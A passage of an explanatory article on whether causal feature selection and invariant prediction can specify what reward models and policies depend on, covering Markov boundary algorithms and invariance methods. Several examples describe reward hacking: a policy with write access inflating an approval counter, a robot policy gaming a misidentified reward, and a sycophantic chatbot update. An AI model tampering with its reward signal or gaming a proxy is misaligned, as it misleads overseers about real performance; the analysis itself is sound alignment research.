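# Can causal feature selection specify what reward models and policies should depend on?

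## Reward models, policies and the causes of a label

Causal feature selection is a family of statistical methods that search data for the variables that cause an outcome, or for a small set of variables that is enough to predict it. Much of this work grew out of problems with far too many measurements, such as finding the few genes that matter to a disease. The same problem comes up when developers train an AI system on human judgements. They want the system's behaviour to depend on some features, such as whether an answer is right, and not on others, such as how long the answer is, but the data seldom separate the two kinds of feature cleanly.

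### From comparisons to a policy

Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so developers collect comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, and the dataset stores that pick as the recorded label. Developers train a *reward model* on such judgements, made by people or by other AI models, so that it can score any new answer. They usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns the network's final internal state into a single number, the score. Training then raises the scores of chosen answers relative to those of rejected ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this method in detail.

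The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link between scores and choices. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean the rater is equally likely to pick either answer. A lead of one point means the rater picks the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$ over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, so scoring the rejected answer far above the chosen one adds more to the loss than scoring it slightly above. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls this "logistic regression on reward differences".

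The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every answer to a given prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so a raw score has no absolute meaning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions about raters, including that preferences are transitive, that a single number captures them, and that it makes no difference which rater judged which pair. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions. More important here, the loss has no term for quality, so using any property of the text that helps predict the label will lower the loss.

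A *policy* is the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does, or more exactly to a probability for each thing it might do. For a language model the observation is the prompt and the action is the whole answer. Developers train the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score of answers that the policy generates. The second measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the model it started as, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that made this recipe standard, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the policy. Recipes in 2026 have many more stages, and for mathematics and code, a program that checks the result often replaces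 the reward model. Reward models fitted to preferences are still used for style and other qualities that no program can check.

### One answer as a causal graph

Whether a reward model has learned the right thing depends on what caused the rater's choice, which a causal graph can represent. Each variable is a node, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows forms a loop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that "direct" is relative to the variables in the graph, since adding an intermediate step turns a direct cause into an indirect one.

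Suppose an assistant answers a question and a rater compares the answer with a fixed alternative. If the rater prefers the assistant's answer, that counts as approval. The variables of interest are the answer's correctness, its length, the rater's belief about its correctness, the recorded label, and a counter on the company's dashboard that tallies approvals. The example also includes the topic and the counter's reading before this answer.

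```
topic → correctness → belief → label → counter
topic → length → belief
earlier reading → counter
```

No arrow runs directly from correctness to the label, because the rater cannot observe correctness directly. The rater reads the answer and forms a view of it, and a long answer looks thorough. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops a theory of how evaluators who cannot fully follow what an AI system did can give feedback that favours behaviour they merely believe to be good. After forming a view, the rater clicks a button, occasionally the wrong one. The counter then goes up by one, though it occasionally misses a click.

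In causal graph terms, the belief is the label's *parent* and the counter is its *child*. Correctness and length are more distant *ancestors*, which affect the label through the belief. The earlier reading is a *spouse* of the label, meaning another parent of one of its children. A spouse can help predict the label when combined with the child they share. An analyst can't learn anything from the earlier reading alone about whether this answer won approval, but can work out the label almost every time by subtracting the earlier reading from the later one.

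The topic is a *confounder* of correctness and length because it has an arrow into each. On well-documented topics, the assistant writes more and is right more often. Long answers therefore tend to be correct, although neither property influences the other.

The *d-separation* rule shows which variables carry information about which others. *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of Judea Pearl's *Causality* (2009), gives the standard statement. To apply the rule, one traces every path between two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point, and checks whether the variables already known block each one.

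- In a chain, knowing the middle variable blocks the path. Once an analyst knows the rater's belief, correctness adds nothing about the label.
- In a fork, where one variable has arrows into two others, knowing the common cause blocks the path. Within a single topic, length is no longer a hint of correctness.
- In a *collider*, where two arrows meet, the path is blocked to begin with, and learning the middle variable or anything downstream of it opens the path.

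The counter and its earlier reading are one case of a collider. Another arises when an analyst keeps only the approved answers. Among approved answers on a given topic, a short one is more likely to be right than a long one, because its length did not help it win approval.

If the known variables block every path between the two variables, the two are independent given the known variables in every probability distribution that fits the graph. If some path stays open, they are dependent in almost all such distributions, except where effects cancel exactly.

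Using the rule in reverse, to infer the arrows from data, is harder. A chain, the same chain reversed, and a fork all produce the same pattern of dependence among three variables. Records of correctness, belief and label alone therefore can't show whether the belief causes the label or the label causes the belief. Here we know the direction from timing, because the rater forms a belief before choosing a label, but in many datasets nothing establishes it.

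### Seeing a variable and setting it

An analyst who sees the counter go up can be nearly certain that the rater approved, because the counter took its value in the normal way and so carries information about its causes. If an engineer edits the counter by hand, the edit overrides those causes and doesn't affect the rater's judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such an intervention as "breaking" the arrows that point into the variable, while every other mechanism in the graph still works. Pearl's notation distinguishes observing a value from setting it. $P(Y \mid X=x)$ is the probability of $Y$ after seeing that $X$ equals $x$, and $P(Y \mid do(X=x))$ is the probability of $Y$ after someone sets $X$ to $x$.

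An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose half the questions are about well-documented topics, where 80% of answers are long and 90% are correct. For the other half, 20% of answers are long and 50% are correct. Within each group, length and correctness are unrelated. Raters approve 90% of correct answers whatever their length, 60% of long wrong answers and 30% of short wrong answers.

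| | Long answers | Short answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, as seen in the data | 85% | 65% | 20 points |
| Approval, if someone sets the length | 81% | 72% | 9 points |
| Correctness, if someone sets the length | 70% | 70% | none |

The 20-point gap in the data arises partly because long answers look better to raters and partly because they come disproportionately from topics on which the assistant is usually right. Setting the length by padding or trimming, without changing the content or its correctness, removes the second cause and leaves only the effect on the rater.

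Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, argue that reward modelling is fundamentally about the effects of interventions. They treat the prompt and the pair of answers as a treatment given to the rater, as in a drug trial, and the label as the outcome. A developer wants to know what the rater would have preferred if the answer had been more concise, and a prediction based on an association in old data can be wrong.

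### Three questions about a label

Nearly all of the variables predict the label, and the counter together with its earlier reading predicts it best. A purely predictive method would therefore correctly select that pair over anything in the answer itself.

Selecting the variables that cause the rater's choice excludes the counter and its earlier reading, since changing either one would not change the choice. It keeps the belief, which is the direct cause, and correctness, length and topic, which affect the choice through the belief.

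If the designers want correct answers, then correctness is the *true reward*, the quality they want increased whether or not anyone measured it. The *intended features* are those they want the reward model or the policy to depend on, here correctness alone. Length is a *spurious feature* because it is correlated with the true reward in the data but does not cause it. Length does cause the label, however, so a method that identified every cause of the label without error would keep it.

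The graph cannot determine which features ought to count, because that depends on the designers' goals. Length, for example, need not always be spurious. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, whose best level is higher for a summary than for creative writing. A designer might reasonably want the reward to depend on length in one task but not in another.

### Choosing inputs, then optimising the score

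Models are usually trained on every input, and the training procedure finds the weights. Feature selection also restricts which variables the model may use. This saves computation and often improves prediction on new cases. *Causality-based Feature Selection* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2019) surveys the field and explains the need for selection by the number of features in some datasets. A gene-expression dataset can have more than 10,000, and one collection of web pages for detecting malicious sites had about 16 million.

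Classical feature selection methods choose features that correlate with the target. Yu and colleagues give the example of yellow fingers, which predict lung cancer in old patient records because smokers used to have them. Once smokers avoid the stains, yellow fingers no longer predict cancer, but smoking still does. Causal methods try to select features like smoking. One family looks for the Markov boundary, the smallest set of variables that makes all others uninformative about the target. Another looks for features whose relation to the target stays the same across data collected in different settings.

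A variable that selection removes can no longer affect the score directly. This is a stronger guarantee than a small weight, but it requires separate variables to remove. A robot's reward model may take a list of joint angles and distances, any of which is easy to delete. A language reward model takes text. Its developers can leave the dashboard counter out of the input, but not length, because the network can work that out from the words. For text, someone must first define the features and find a way to measure them.

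If the reward model only predicted labels on more data of the same kind, spurious features would do little harm and might even help. Optimisation changes this, because a policy sets the features of its own answers. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a policy trained on a reward model that has learned only to favour length can make every answer long. Based on the old data, the developers would expect 85% approval, but raters would approve 81%. That would look like progress from the 75% approved before training, even though the share of correct answers would still be 70%.

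Lambert distinguishes this failure, over-optimisation, from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same task, so a held-out test set exposes it. In over-optimisation, the policy gets better at earning the score, but a higher score no longer means behaviour closer to what the designers wanted. A well-known example of the behaviour that can result is OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which praised a user's claim to be both "god" and a "prophet". According to Lambert, preference data that give too much weight to sounding supportive can reinforce this sort of reply.

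Experiments in simulation, where the true reward is known, show that a reward model can do well on a held-out test and still reward the wrong behaviour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used 52,326 comparisons to train a reward model for a robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. The model ranked 97.6% of held-out pairs correctly. But it had learned to favour a lower signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance, because the spoon approached from the front in nearly all the training examples, and there the two agree. A policy optimised for the learned reward moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head, where the signed difference is lower but the distance is not. This policy succeeded at feeding in 60% of trials, against 99% for a policy trained on the true reward, yet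 the learned reward gave it more than twice the other policy's score.

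## What Markov boundary discovery guarantees

A target's Markov boundary is the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about the target. The boundary is therefore enough to predict the target as well as the full data allow. Algorithms can search thousands of variables for the boundary and provably find it under certain assumptions. These proofs cover prediction on new data from the same distribution, but not what happens once a policy starts changing the variables.

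### The theorem and its origins

Two conditions link a causal graph to data. Under the *Markov condition*, a variable is independent of every variable that isn't downstream of it, given its parents' values. Under *faithfulness*, every independence in the data follows from the graph, not from coincidence or cancellation. If both hold, the target has exactly one Markov boundary, made up of its parents, children and spouses.

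The d-separation rule shows why this set is enough. Knowing the variables in the set blocks every path from the target to a variable outside it. If the path leaves through a parent, knowing the parent blocks it. If it leaves through a child and continues to the child's own effects, knowing the child blocks it. If it enters a child and leaves through another of the child's causes, the child is a collider, so knowing it opens the path. But that other cause is a spouse, and knowing the spouse blocks the path again.

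Every variable in the set is also necessary. Under faithfulness, a variable stays dependent on its direct causes and effects whatever else we condition on, so any sufficient set must include the parents and children. Conditioning on the children makes the spouses informative, so the set must include them too. Since every sufficient set contains all of these variables, there is only one boundary.

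In the earlier graph, the Markov boundary of the rater's label consists of the rater's belief, the dashboard counter and the counter's earlier reading. Correctness is outside the boundary because correctness affects the label only through the belief. If nobody recorded the belief, the boundary would include correctness and length instead.

"Smallest" here means the smallest set needed to predict probabilities. Predicting only the more likely label may require fewer variables, since a feature that moves the chance of approval from 60% to 70% never changes the prediction.

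*A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (Yu, Liu and Li, 2018) traces the concept of a Markov boundary to Judea Pearl's 1988 work. Koller and Sahami brought it into feature selection in *Toward Optimal Feature Selection* (1996). Their rule drops a feature if it adds little or no information to the remaining features. This removes irrelevant features and also redundant ones, which a ranking by correlation would keep. However, their algorithm only approximates the rule and isn't guaranteed to find the boundary. Margaritis and Thrun's Grow-Shrink (1999) was the first practical algorithm with a proof of correctness.

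### Growing and shrinking a candidate set

Grow-Shrink builds a candidate set one variable at a time and then prunes it. Suppose an analyst working with the invented approval data from the earlier example has the correctness, length and topic of each answer, but not the rater's belief or the counter. Raters approve 90% of correct answers and 39% of wrong ones, a gap of 51 points. The approval gap is 23 points between well-documented topics and the rest, and 20 points between long and short answers. Grow-Shrink considers the variables in order from the largest gap to the smallest.

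1. Correctness goes in, because it predicts approval on its own.
2. Topic goes in if it still helps once correctness is known. It does: among wrong answers, raters approve 54% on well-documented topics and 36% on the others.
3. Length goes in as well. Among wrong answers on the same topic, raters approve 60% of the long ones and 30% of the short ones.
4. The shrinking phase then removes any variable that the rest make uninformative. Among wrong answers of the same length, topic makes no difference, so it comes out. Correctness and length stay.

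Topic entered the set only because length wasn't in it yet. *Algorithms for Large Scale Markov Blanket Discovery* (Tsamardinos, Aliferis and Statnikov, 2003) introduced IAMB (Incremental Association Markov Blanket), which avoids this by ranking the remaining variables again after every addition. Once correctness is in the set, length separates the wrong answers better than topic does, so IAMB adds length next and topic never qualifies.

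The new ranking matters most for spouses. A spouse usually has little association with the target until their common child is in the set, so a fixed ranking places it late. By then the set may contain many false entries, and each one divides the data into smaller groups. A common rule of thumb is to have at least five examples, on average, for every combination of values in a test. With ten yes-or-no variables already in the set, testing one more against a yes-or-no target involves 4,096 combinations, which requires at least 20,480 examples under this rule.

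*HITON* (Aliferis, Tsamardinos and Statnikov, 2003) introduced an algorithm of the same name that needs less data than Grow-Shrink and IAMB. It looks for the parents and children first, adding variables in order of their association with the target. After each addition, it drops any member that is independent of the target given *some subset* of the other members. These tests can use small subsets, whereas Grow-Shrink and IAMB always condition on the entire candidate set. Searching the subsets takes more computing time, since ten members have 1,024 subsets. To find spouses, HITON then tests whether the neighbours of each variable it has kept become informative about the target once the shared neighbour is known.

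In 2005, Peña and colleagues found a flaw in the original version of HITON. Suppose a weekly report estimates the growth in approvals from the counter's two readings, with some clerical errors. The report is not a child of the label, but it adds no information about the label only when both readings are known. HITON's first stage has already discarded the earlier reading, which is unrelated to the label by itself, so no subset it tries will eliminate the report. This happens even with unlimited data. Yu and colleagues describe the correction, a symmetry check that keeps a variable only if a search around that variable also finds the label. A search around the report would not find the label, so the check removes the report.

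All of these proofs assume that the independence tests give correct answers. With real samples the tests are sometimes wrong, and accuracy then depends on the amount of data and the number of variables.

### When faithfulness fails

Suppose a reward is 1 when an answer is in the language the user requested and 0 otherwise. Half the requests are for English and half for French, and the assistant picks its language by a separate coin flip. English and French answers then each earn the reward half the time, as do answers to English and French requests. Neither the requested language nor the answer's language alone is associated with the reward, but together they determine it.

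Grow-Shrink and IAMB both start with an empty set, test each variable alone, find no dependence and stop. Tsamardinos, Aliferis and Statnikov use the same exclusive-or structure to correct an earlier claim about Grow-Shrink. The algorithm's original proof assumed only that the boundary was unique. Here the two languages are the unique boundary, and the algorithm still misses it.

If the probabilities were drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance of such an exact violation would be zero. But developers choose their training data, and a team that deliberately balances its languages may create one. If instead 80% of requests and, independently, 80% of answers were in English, an English answer would match 80% of the time and a French one 20%, so the search would succeed.

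Near-violations, such as the dashboard counter, cause the same trouble in a limited sample. An analyst can infer almost nothing about the last click from a reading of 48,213 without knowing that the previous reading was 48,212. Together the two readings predict the label better than anything else, but a greedy search could easily miss both, which would happen to help someone building a reward model.

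*High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski, 2026) replaces faithfulness with an assumption that allows for such cases. The order of a dependence is the number of other variables we must know to detect it. An ordinary association has order 0. The language example has order 1, because the answer's language matters only once we know which language the user requested. If a target is 1 when an odd number of three coins land heads, each coin's dependence on the target has order 2.

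Under *k-order faithfulness*, every connection in the graph must show up at some order no higher than $k$. More exactly, whenever a set $S$ fails to separate $X$ from $Y$ in the graph, there must be a set $Z$ of at most $k$ other variables such that

$$Y \not\perp X \mid Z \cup S' \quad \text{for every } S' \subseteq S.$$

Once $Z$ is known, $X$ and $Y$ are dependent, and they remain dependent whichever variables in $S$ are also known. Under ordinary faithfulness, any two variables joined by an arrow meet this condition with $k=0$, because they stay dependent whatever other variables are known.

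The kOMB algorithm is a version of Grow-Shrink that can add several variables at once. With $k=1$, it first tests the answer's language alone, which is uninformative. It then tests it again conditional on the requested language, detects a dependence and adds both variables. Before adding anything, it checks whether a small subset of the current candidates accounts for the dependence. The usual shrinking phase follows.

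Lee and colleagues tested kOMB on the three-coin target, which followed the rule 90% of the time, with samples of 100. They measured F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed variables and false entries. With $k=2$, kOMB recovered every boundary perfectly and scored 1, while Grow-Shrink scored 0.025. The extra search also helped where faithfulness holds but data are scarce. For a target that is usually 1 when exactly one of three coins lands heads, kOMB with $k=2$ again scored 1, while Grow-Shrink scored 0.31.

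However, the worst-case running time grows as $n^{k+1}$, where $n$ is the number of variables. With 1,000 variables, raising $k$ from 0 to 2 multiplies it by at least a million. Conditioning on more variables weakens each test, and $k=2$ did worse than $k=1$ on two benchmark networks whose variables take many values. An analyst must also choose $k$ without knowing the order of the dependences in the data.

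Without faithfulness, there may also be several boundaries. Yabe (2020) points out in *Causality and Robust Optimization* that analysts routinely break faithfulness by computing new features from old ones. For example, if a dataset stores the length of each answer in both characters and bytes, and every character takes one byte, either feature makes the other redundant. One boundary can then include the character count and another the byte count. Ten features duplicated this way can give 1,024 boundaries. The TIE\* algorithm looks for all of them by finding one boundary, deleting some of its features from the data, searching again, and checking whether the new set is also sufficient.

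Duplicated lengths are harmless, but other duplicates can cause problems. If every correct answer in a dataset cites a source and no wrong answer does, citation and correctness are interchangeable for prediction. An algorithm that returns only one Markov boundary might include either, and the developers could not find out which one matters by analyzing the same data further.

### A hidden common cause

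Causal sufficiency is the assumption that every common cause of two measured variables is itself measured. Suppose the developers pay experts to grade correctness, then search each answer's recorded properties for the Markov boundary of correctness itself. If topic is recorded, the boundary is topic alone, because length doesn't help predict correctness within a topic. If topic isn't recorded, length replaces it in the boundary, even though length neither causes correctness nor results from it. Length now helps predict correctness, since 82% of long answers are correct but only 58% of short ones are.

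Tsamardinos, Borboudakis and colleagues (2017), in *Massively-Parallel Feature Selection for Big Data*, prove that their version of the grow-and-shrink search still finds the boundary when there are hidden common causes, provided that a form of faithfulness holds. But the boundary is then larger, because it also includes variables that share a hidden cause with the target and others connected to the target through an unbroken chain of colliders of any length.

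So the predictive guarantee does not require causal sufficiency. We need that assumption to conclude that the variables in the boundary are the target's causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. This conclusion is why the method is called causal, but we cannot tell from the data whether it is justified.

### The best predictor as a reward

Now suppose that all the assumptions hold and the algorithm finds the right boundary. Let $C$ be a measured cause of the true reward $R$, and let $D$ be a reading taken afterwards, like the dashboard counter:

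$$R = C + \text{noise of variance } 1, \qquad D = R + \text{noise of variance } 0.25.$$

The boundary of $R$ is $C$ and $D$ together. If the noise terms are normally distributed, the best prediction weights each source by the inverse of its noise variance, which is 1 for $C$ and 4 for $D$. This gives

$$\hat R = 0.2\,C + 0.8\,D.$$

Its mean squared error is 0.2, compared with 1 for the best prediction from $C$ alone. Any procedure that selects features for predictive accuracy will keep $D$ and give it most of the weight.

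A policy that can set $D$ directly, such as an agent with write access to the dashboard, can raise $D$ by 10 and gain 8 points of score without changing $R$. Tampering also weakens the incentive to do the real work. Without tampering, raising $C$ by one raises the expected score by one, because $D$ rises with $R$, but this gain falls to 0.2 once the policy has fixed $D$.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. In 2018, Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises.

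- In the *regressional* form, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for luck.
- In the *extremal* form, optimisation moves into a range where the old relationship no longer holds.
- In the *causal* form, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) puts it, intervening on one may fail to affect the other.
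- In the *adversarial* form, someone games the proxy deliberately.

The counter is a case of the causal form. It fails even without extreme values, since the first point the policy adds to $D$ is as worthless as the hundredth. A correlation through a common cause fails in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) again gives the example of answer length, which can correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be both longer and better.

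El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. Editing the counter is only useless in itself, but it becomes harmful if the effort would otherwise have gone into $C$.

### Gaming and improvement

Research on *strategic classification* studies the same problem with people instead of policies. Applicants learn how a classifier judges them and change their features to suit it. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) treats each change as an intervention in a causal graph. A change that raises the true outcome is improvement, and one that raises only the classifier's prediction is gaming. The paper gives the example of a software company that favours applicants with many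 open-source contributions. This rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, but gaming if good engineers simply contribute more, and the same hiring records can fit either explanation.

A reward can sometimes use an effect of the target and still encourage people to improve the target, as a counterexample from Miller and colleagues shows. In it, a cause $X$ raises the outcome $Y$, which raises a reading $Z$, and the classifier uses only $Z$. Applicants can change both $X$ and $Z$. If changing both together takes less effort than changing $Z$ alone, applicants will raise $X$ as well, which improves $Y$. An exam score can work this way when studying is the easiest way to raise it.

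Suppose the same kind of agent chooses new values for $C$ and $D$ in the earlier reward example, with a penalty of half the sum of the squared changes. Under the boundary-based score, it raises $C$ by 0.2 and $D$ by 0.8, which increases the score by 0.68 and the true reward by 0.2. The true reward increases more if the score is $C$ alone, even though $C$ alone is a less accurate predictor. The agent then raises $C$ by 1, and both the score and the true reward increase by 1.

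Much of the earlier work on strategic classification assumed that changing features never changes the true outcome, so every response counts as gaming. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) drops that assumption. A learner must then anticipate shifts in both the features people present and the resulting outcomes.

### Keeping only the parents

In the example, discarding $D$ works because $R$ responds to $C$ in the same way whether $C is set or only observed. More generally, if the features include all of the target's direct causes and none of its effects, and no hidden common cause interferes, then a prediction from those features also holds when someone sets them. So a repaired method would find the boundary and keep only the parents.

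It is hard to tell which members of the Markov boundary are parents, because Grow-Shrink, IAMB and HITON rely on tests of independence, which is symmetric. In the example, $C$ and $D$ are dependent but become independent given $R$. This pattern fits the chain $C \to R \to D$, the reverse chain $D \to R \to C$ and the fork $C \leftarrow R \to D$ equally well.

A second cause of $R$ can reveal which way the arrows point. Suppose $B$ also affects $R$ and is unrelated to $C$. Then $B$ and $C$ are independent but become dependent once we know $R$. Only a collider produces this pattern, so both arrows must point into $R$. $C$ and $D$ become independent given $R$, so $R$ is not a collider between them, and the arrow between $R$ and $D$ must point out of $R$. Some algorithms look for such patterns, working outwards from the target until they have separated its causes from its effects or can go no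 further. Often they can't separate them all, and finding the direction of the remaining arrows requires experiments.

Miller and colleagues prove that designing good incentives does not avoid this problem. They consider a procedure that takes data and the costs of changing each feature, and always either returns a classifier that encourages improvement or correctly reports that none exists. For any two variables $V$ and $W$ with an arrow between them, we can make $W$ the target and make it prohibitively costly to change anything but $V$. If $V$ causes $W$, changing $V$ can raise $W$, so the procedure returns a classifier. If $W$ causes $V$, changing $V$ does not affect $W$, so the procedure reports that no such classifier exists. Running the procedure once per arrow would therefore reveal the direction of every arrow in the graph. Observational data cannot in general reveal these directions,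 so no such procedure can work from observational data alone. The proof assumes that some change to each cause raises the average of its effect, which is true of most standard models but not all.

Yabe considers decisions in which every feature is recorded before the target occurs. No feature can then be an effect of the target, and without effects there are no spouses, so under faithfulness and causal sufficiency the Markov boundary contains only the target's parents.

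Faithfulness still matters, though. In Yabe's example, a shopkeeper charges more for umbrellas when it rains, and rain raises demand by more than the higher price lowers it. If the price follows the weather exactly, it carries the same information, so a feature selector can drop the weather as redundant. The resulting model predicts demand well but associates high prices with high demand. A program that uses it to set prices will raise them on a dry day and lose sales. Yabe proposes restoring features that add nothing to prediction but are needed to separate the effect of price from that of weather. Under certain assumptions, this turns a hidden bias into extra variance in the predictions, which an optimiser can measure and avoid.

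For language reward models, the rater judges a finished answer, so no property of the answer can be an effect of the rater's label. Developers can exclude the counter on timing alone, because it changes after the label is given. If the other assumptions hold, the label's Markov boundary among the answer's properties contains only causes of the label. In the approval data, those are correctness and length, the pair that Grow-Shrink returned. A reward model that captured both effects exactly would still reward padding, because turning a short wrong answer into a long wrong one raises its chance of approval from 30% to 60%.

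## What invariance across environments guarantees

A Markov boundary can mix causes with effects, and data from several environments can sometimes separate them when a single dataset can't, as is often the case. An *environment* is a setting in which someone collected data, and in which some causal mechanisms may differ from those in other settings. Suppose raters judge answers the same way in every environment, but the answers differ. A prediction based on what the raters respond to will then hold up in every environment, while the accuracy of one based on a by-product will tend to vary between environments.

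### Testing every subset

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a procedure called invariant causal prediction (ICP).

1. List every subset of the features, from the empty set to the full set.
2. For each subset, test whether the target relates to those features in the same way in every environment. In the linear version, the regression slopes must match and the leftover errors must have the same distribution.
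3. Return the features that belong to every subset that passed.

Suppose experts have measured the reward $R$, correctness $C$ and length $L$ of many answers, all on continuous scales with an average of zero. In both environments, $R = C + \text{noise}$. In environment 1, $C$ has variance 1 and $L = C + \text{noise}$, so better answers tend to be longer. In environment 2, $C$ has variance 4 and $L = -C + \text{noise}$, so better answers tend to be shorter. All the noise terms are independent and have variance 1.

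| Subset | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | $R$ has variance 2 | $R$ has variance 5 | Fails |
| $L$ | Slope 0.5 | Slope −0.8 | Fails |
| $C$ | Slope 1, error variance 1 | Slope 1, error variance 1 | Passes |
| $C$ and $L$ | Slopes 1 and 0, error variance 1 | Slopes 1 and 0, error variance 1 | Passes |

When length is the only predictor, its slope is its covariance with the reward divided by its variance, which is 1/2 in environment 1 and −4/5 in environment 2. Length alone therefore fails the invariance test, while correctness alone and correctness with length both pass. Length passes alongside correctness because it adds nothing to the prediction once correctness is included, so its slope is zero in both environments. ICP returns the intersection of the passing subsets, which is $\{C\}$.

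If $C$ instead has variance 1 in both environments and nothing else changes, length still fails, since its slope goes from 0.5 to −0.5. But $R$ now has variance 2 in both environments, so the empty set passes and ICP selects no features. The reversal in how length relates to correctness is enough to rule out length, but for ICP to select correctness, the environments must also differ in a way that affects the reward through correctness.

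### A guarantee against false causes

Let $S^*$ be the target's direct causes among the features, $\hat S$ the set that ICP returns, and $\alpha$ the chance that the test rejects a subset that really is invariant, say 5%. Peters and colleagues prove that

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Because $S^*$ is invariant, it passes its test with probability at least $1-\alpha$. When it passes, the intersection cannot contain anything outside $S^*$, which proves the guarantee. With 20 features, ICP may run more than a million tests, but the guarantee depends only on the test of $S^*$ being correct.

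The guarantee doesn't require faithfulness, because it relies only on the target having the same distribution in every environment once we know its direct causes. Coincidences and cancellations can let wrong subsets pass the invariance test too, but these extra subsets can only remove variables from the intersection.

Grow-Shrink fails on the earlier example of a reward for answering in the requested language when both languages are evenly balanced. ICP can succeed if it also has data from a second environment, in which 80% of requests and, independently, 80% of answers are in English. The share of matches rises from 50% in the first environment to 68% in the second, so the empty set fails the invariance test. Among English answers the share rises from 50% to 80%, so the answer's language alone also fails, as does the requested language alone. Only the pair passes, so ICP returns both features.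 If every environment were evenly balanced, ICP would return neither, which is unhelpful but not false.

An empty output always satisfies the guarantee, and it can arise in several ways. With a single environment, every subset passes because there is nothing to compare. With similar environments or little data, the tests can reject few subsets. Two correlated features can also substitute for each other, so that one passing subset contains only the first, another contains only the second, and the intersection contains neither.

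Peters and colleagues applied the method to records of 4,739 American school pupils to look for causes of getting a university degree. They made two environments by separating pupils who lived within 10 miles of a four-year college from those who lived further away. Of 8,192 possible subsets of features, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Only the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a degree had a clear effect across all of those subsets. Family income and the other features may well matter, but that couldn't be established from these two environments.

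With unlimited data, adding environments can enlarge but never shrink the set of causes that ICP can identify. In linear models with normally distributed noise, ICP can identify all of the target's causes if we intervene on each feature separately, setting it to a value other than its usual average. A single extra environment that disturbs the noise in every feature at once is also enough. For some graphs, one well-placed intervention is enough. Intervening on an effect of the target only rules out that effect, and intervening on a variable unrelated to all the others doesn't help.

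### What the environments may change

The guarantee holds only if no environment changes the target's mechanism. Environments may change anything else, and the analyst doesn't have to know what they changed. If a few environments might have changed the target's mechanism, the analyst can assume a maximum number that did and accept a subset of features if it is invariant across all but that many environments. This weakens the test, so it usually identifies fewer causes.

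The other main danger is hidden confounding, where a hidden common cause of the target and one of its direct causes can make even the correct subset fail. A hidden variable that affects only the target is harmless if it behaves the same in every environment, because it is then part of the noise.

The method then often finds nothing. If nobody had measured correctness in the first version of the numerical example, the only subsets left would be the empty set and length, and both fail. When no subset passes, the analyst learns that some assumption is wrong. A wrong subset could also pass, but Peters and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, the output will still contain only ancestors of the target. It might include an indirect cause, such as the topic of a question, but not an effect, such as the dashboard counter.

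They also describe a version that tolerates hidden common causes, as long as those causes are unrelated to which environment a case comes from. This version requires the leftover errors to have the same distribution in every environment, but not to be independent of the features. Ordinary regression can't find the right coefficients under this weaker condition. For general interventions, they offer only a search over a grid of possible coefficients, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of features.

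### Learning the features as well

ICP chooses among variables that someone has already defined. Text and images arrive as thousands of tokens or pixels, none of which is a plausible cause of anything by itself. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a training objective (IRM) that learns the features too. A network $\Phi$ turns the input into a representation, and a predictor $w$ turns the representation into an output. With $\mathcal{L}_e$ as the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

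$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e \mathcal{L}_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} \mathcal{L}_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

The constraint requires that the same predictor, applied to the representation, be optimal in each environment. If the representation includes the grassy background behind a cow, the best weight on grass will be higher where 90% of cows stand on grass than where 80% do, so the representation has to exclude the background.

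Solving this exactly is impractical, because each constraint is an optimisation problem of its own. The version that people run, IRMv1, fixes the predictor at 1, so that $\Phi$ produces the output directly, and adds a penalty:

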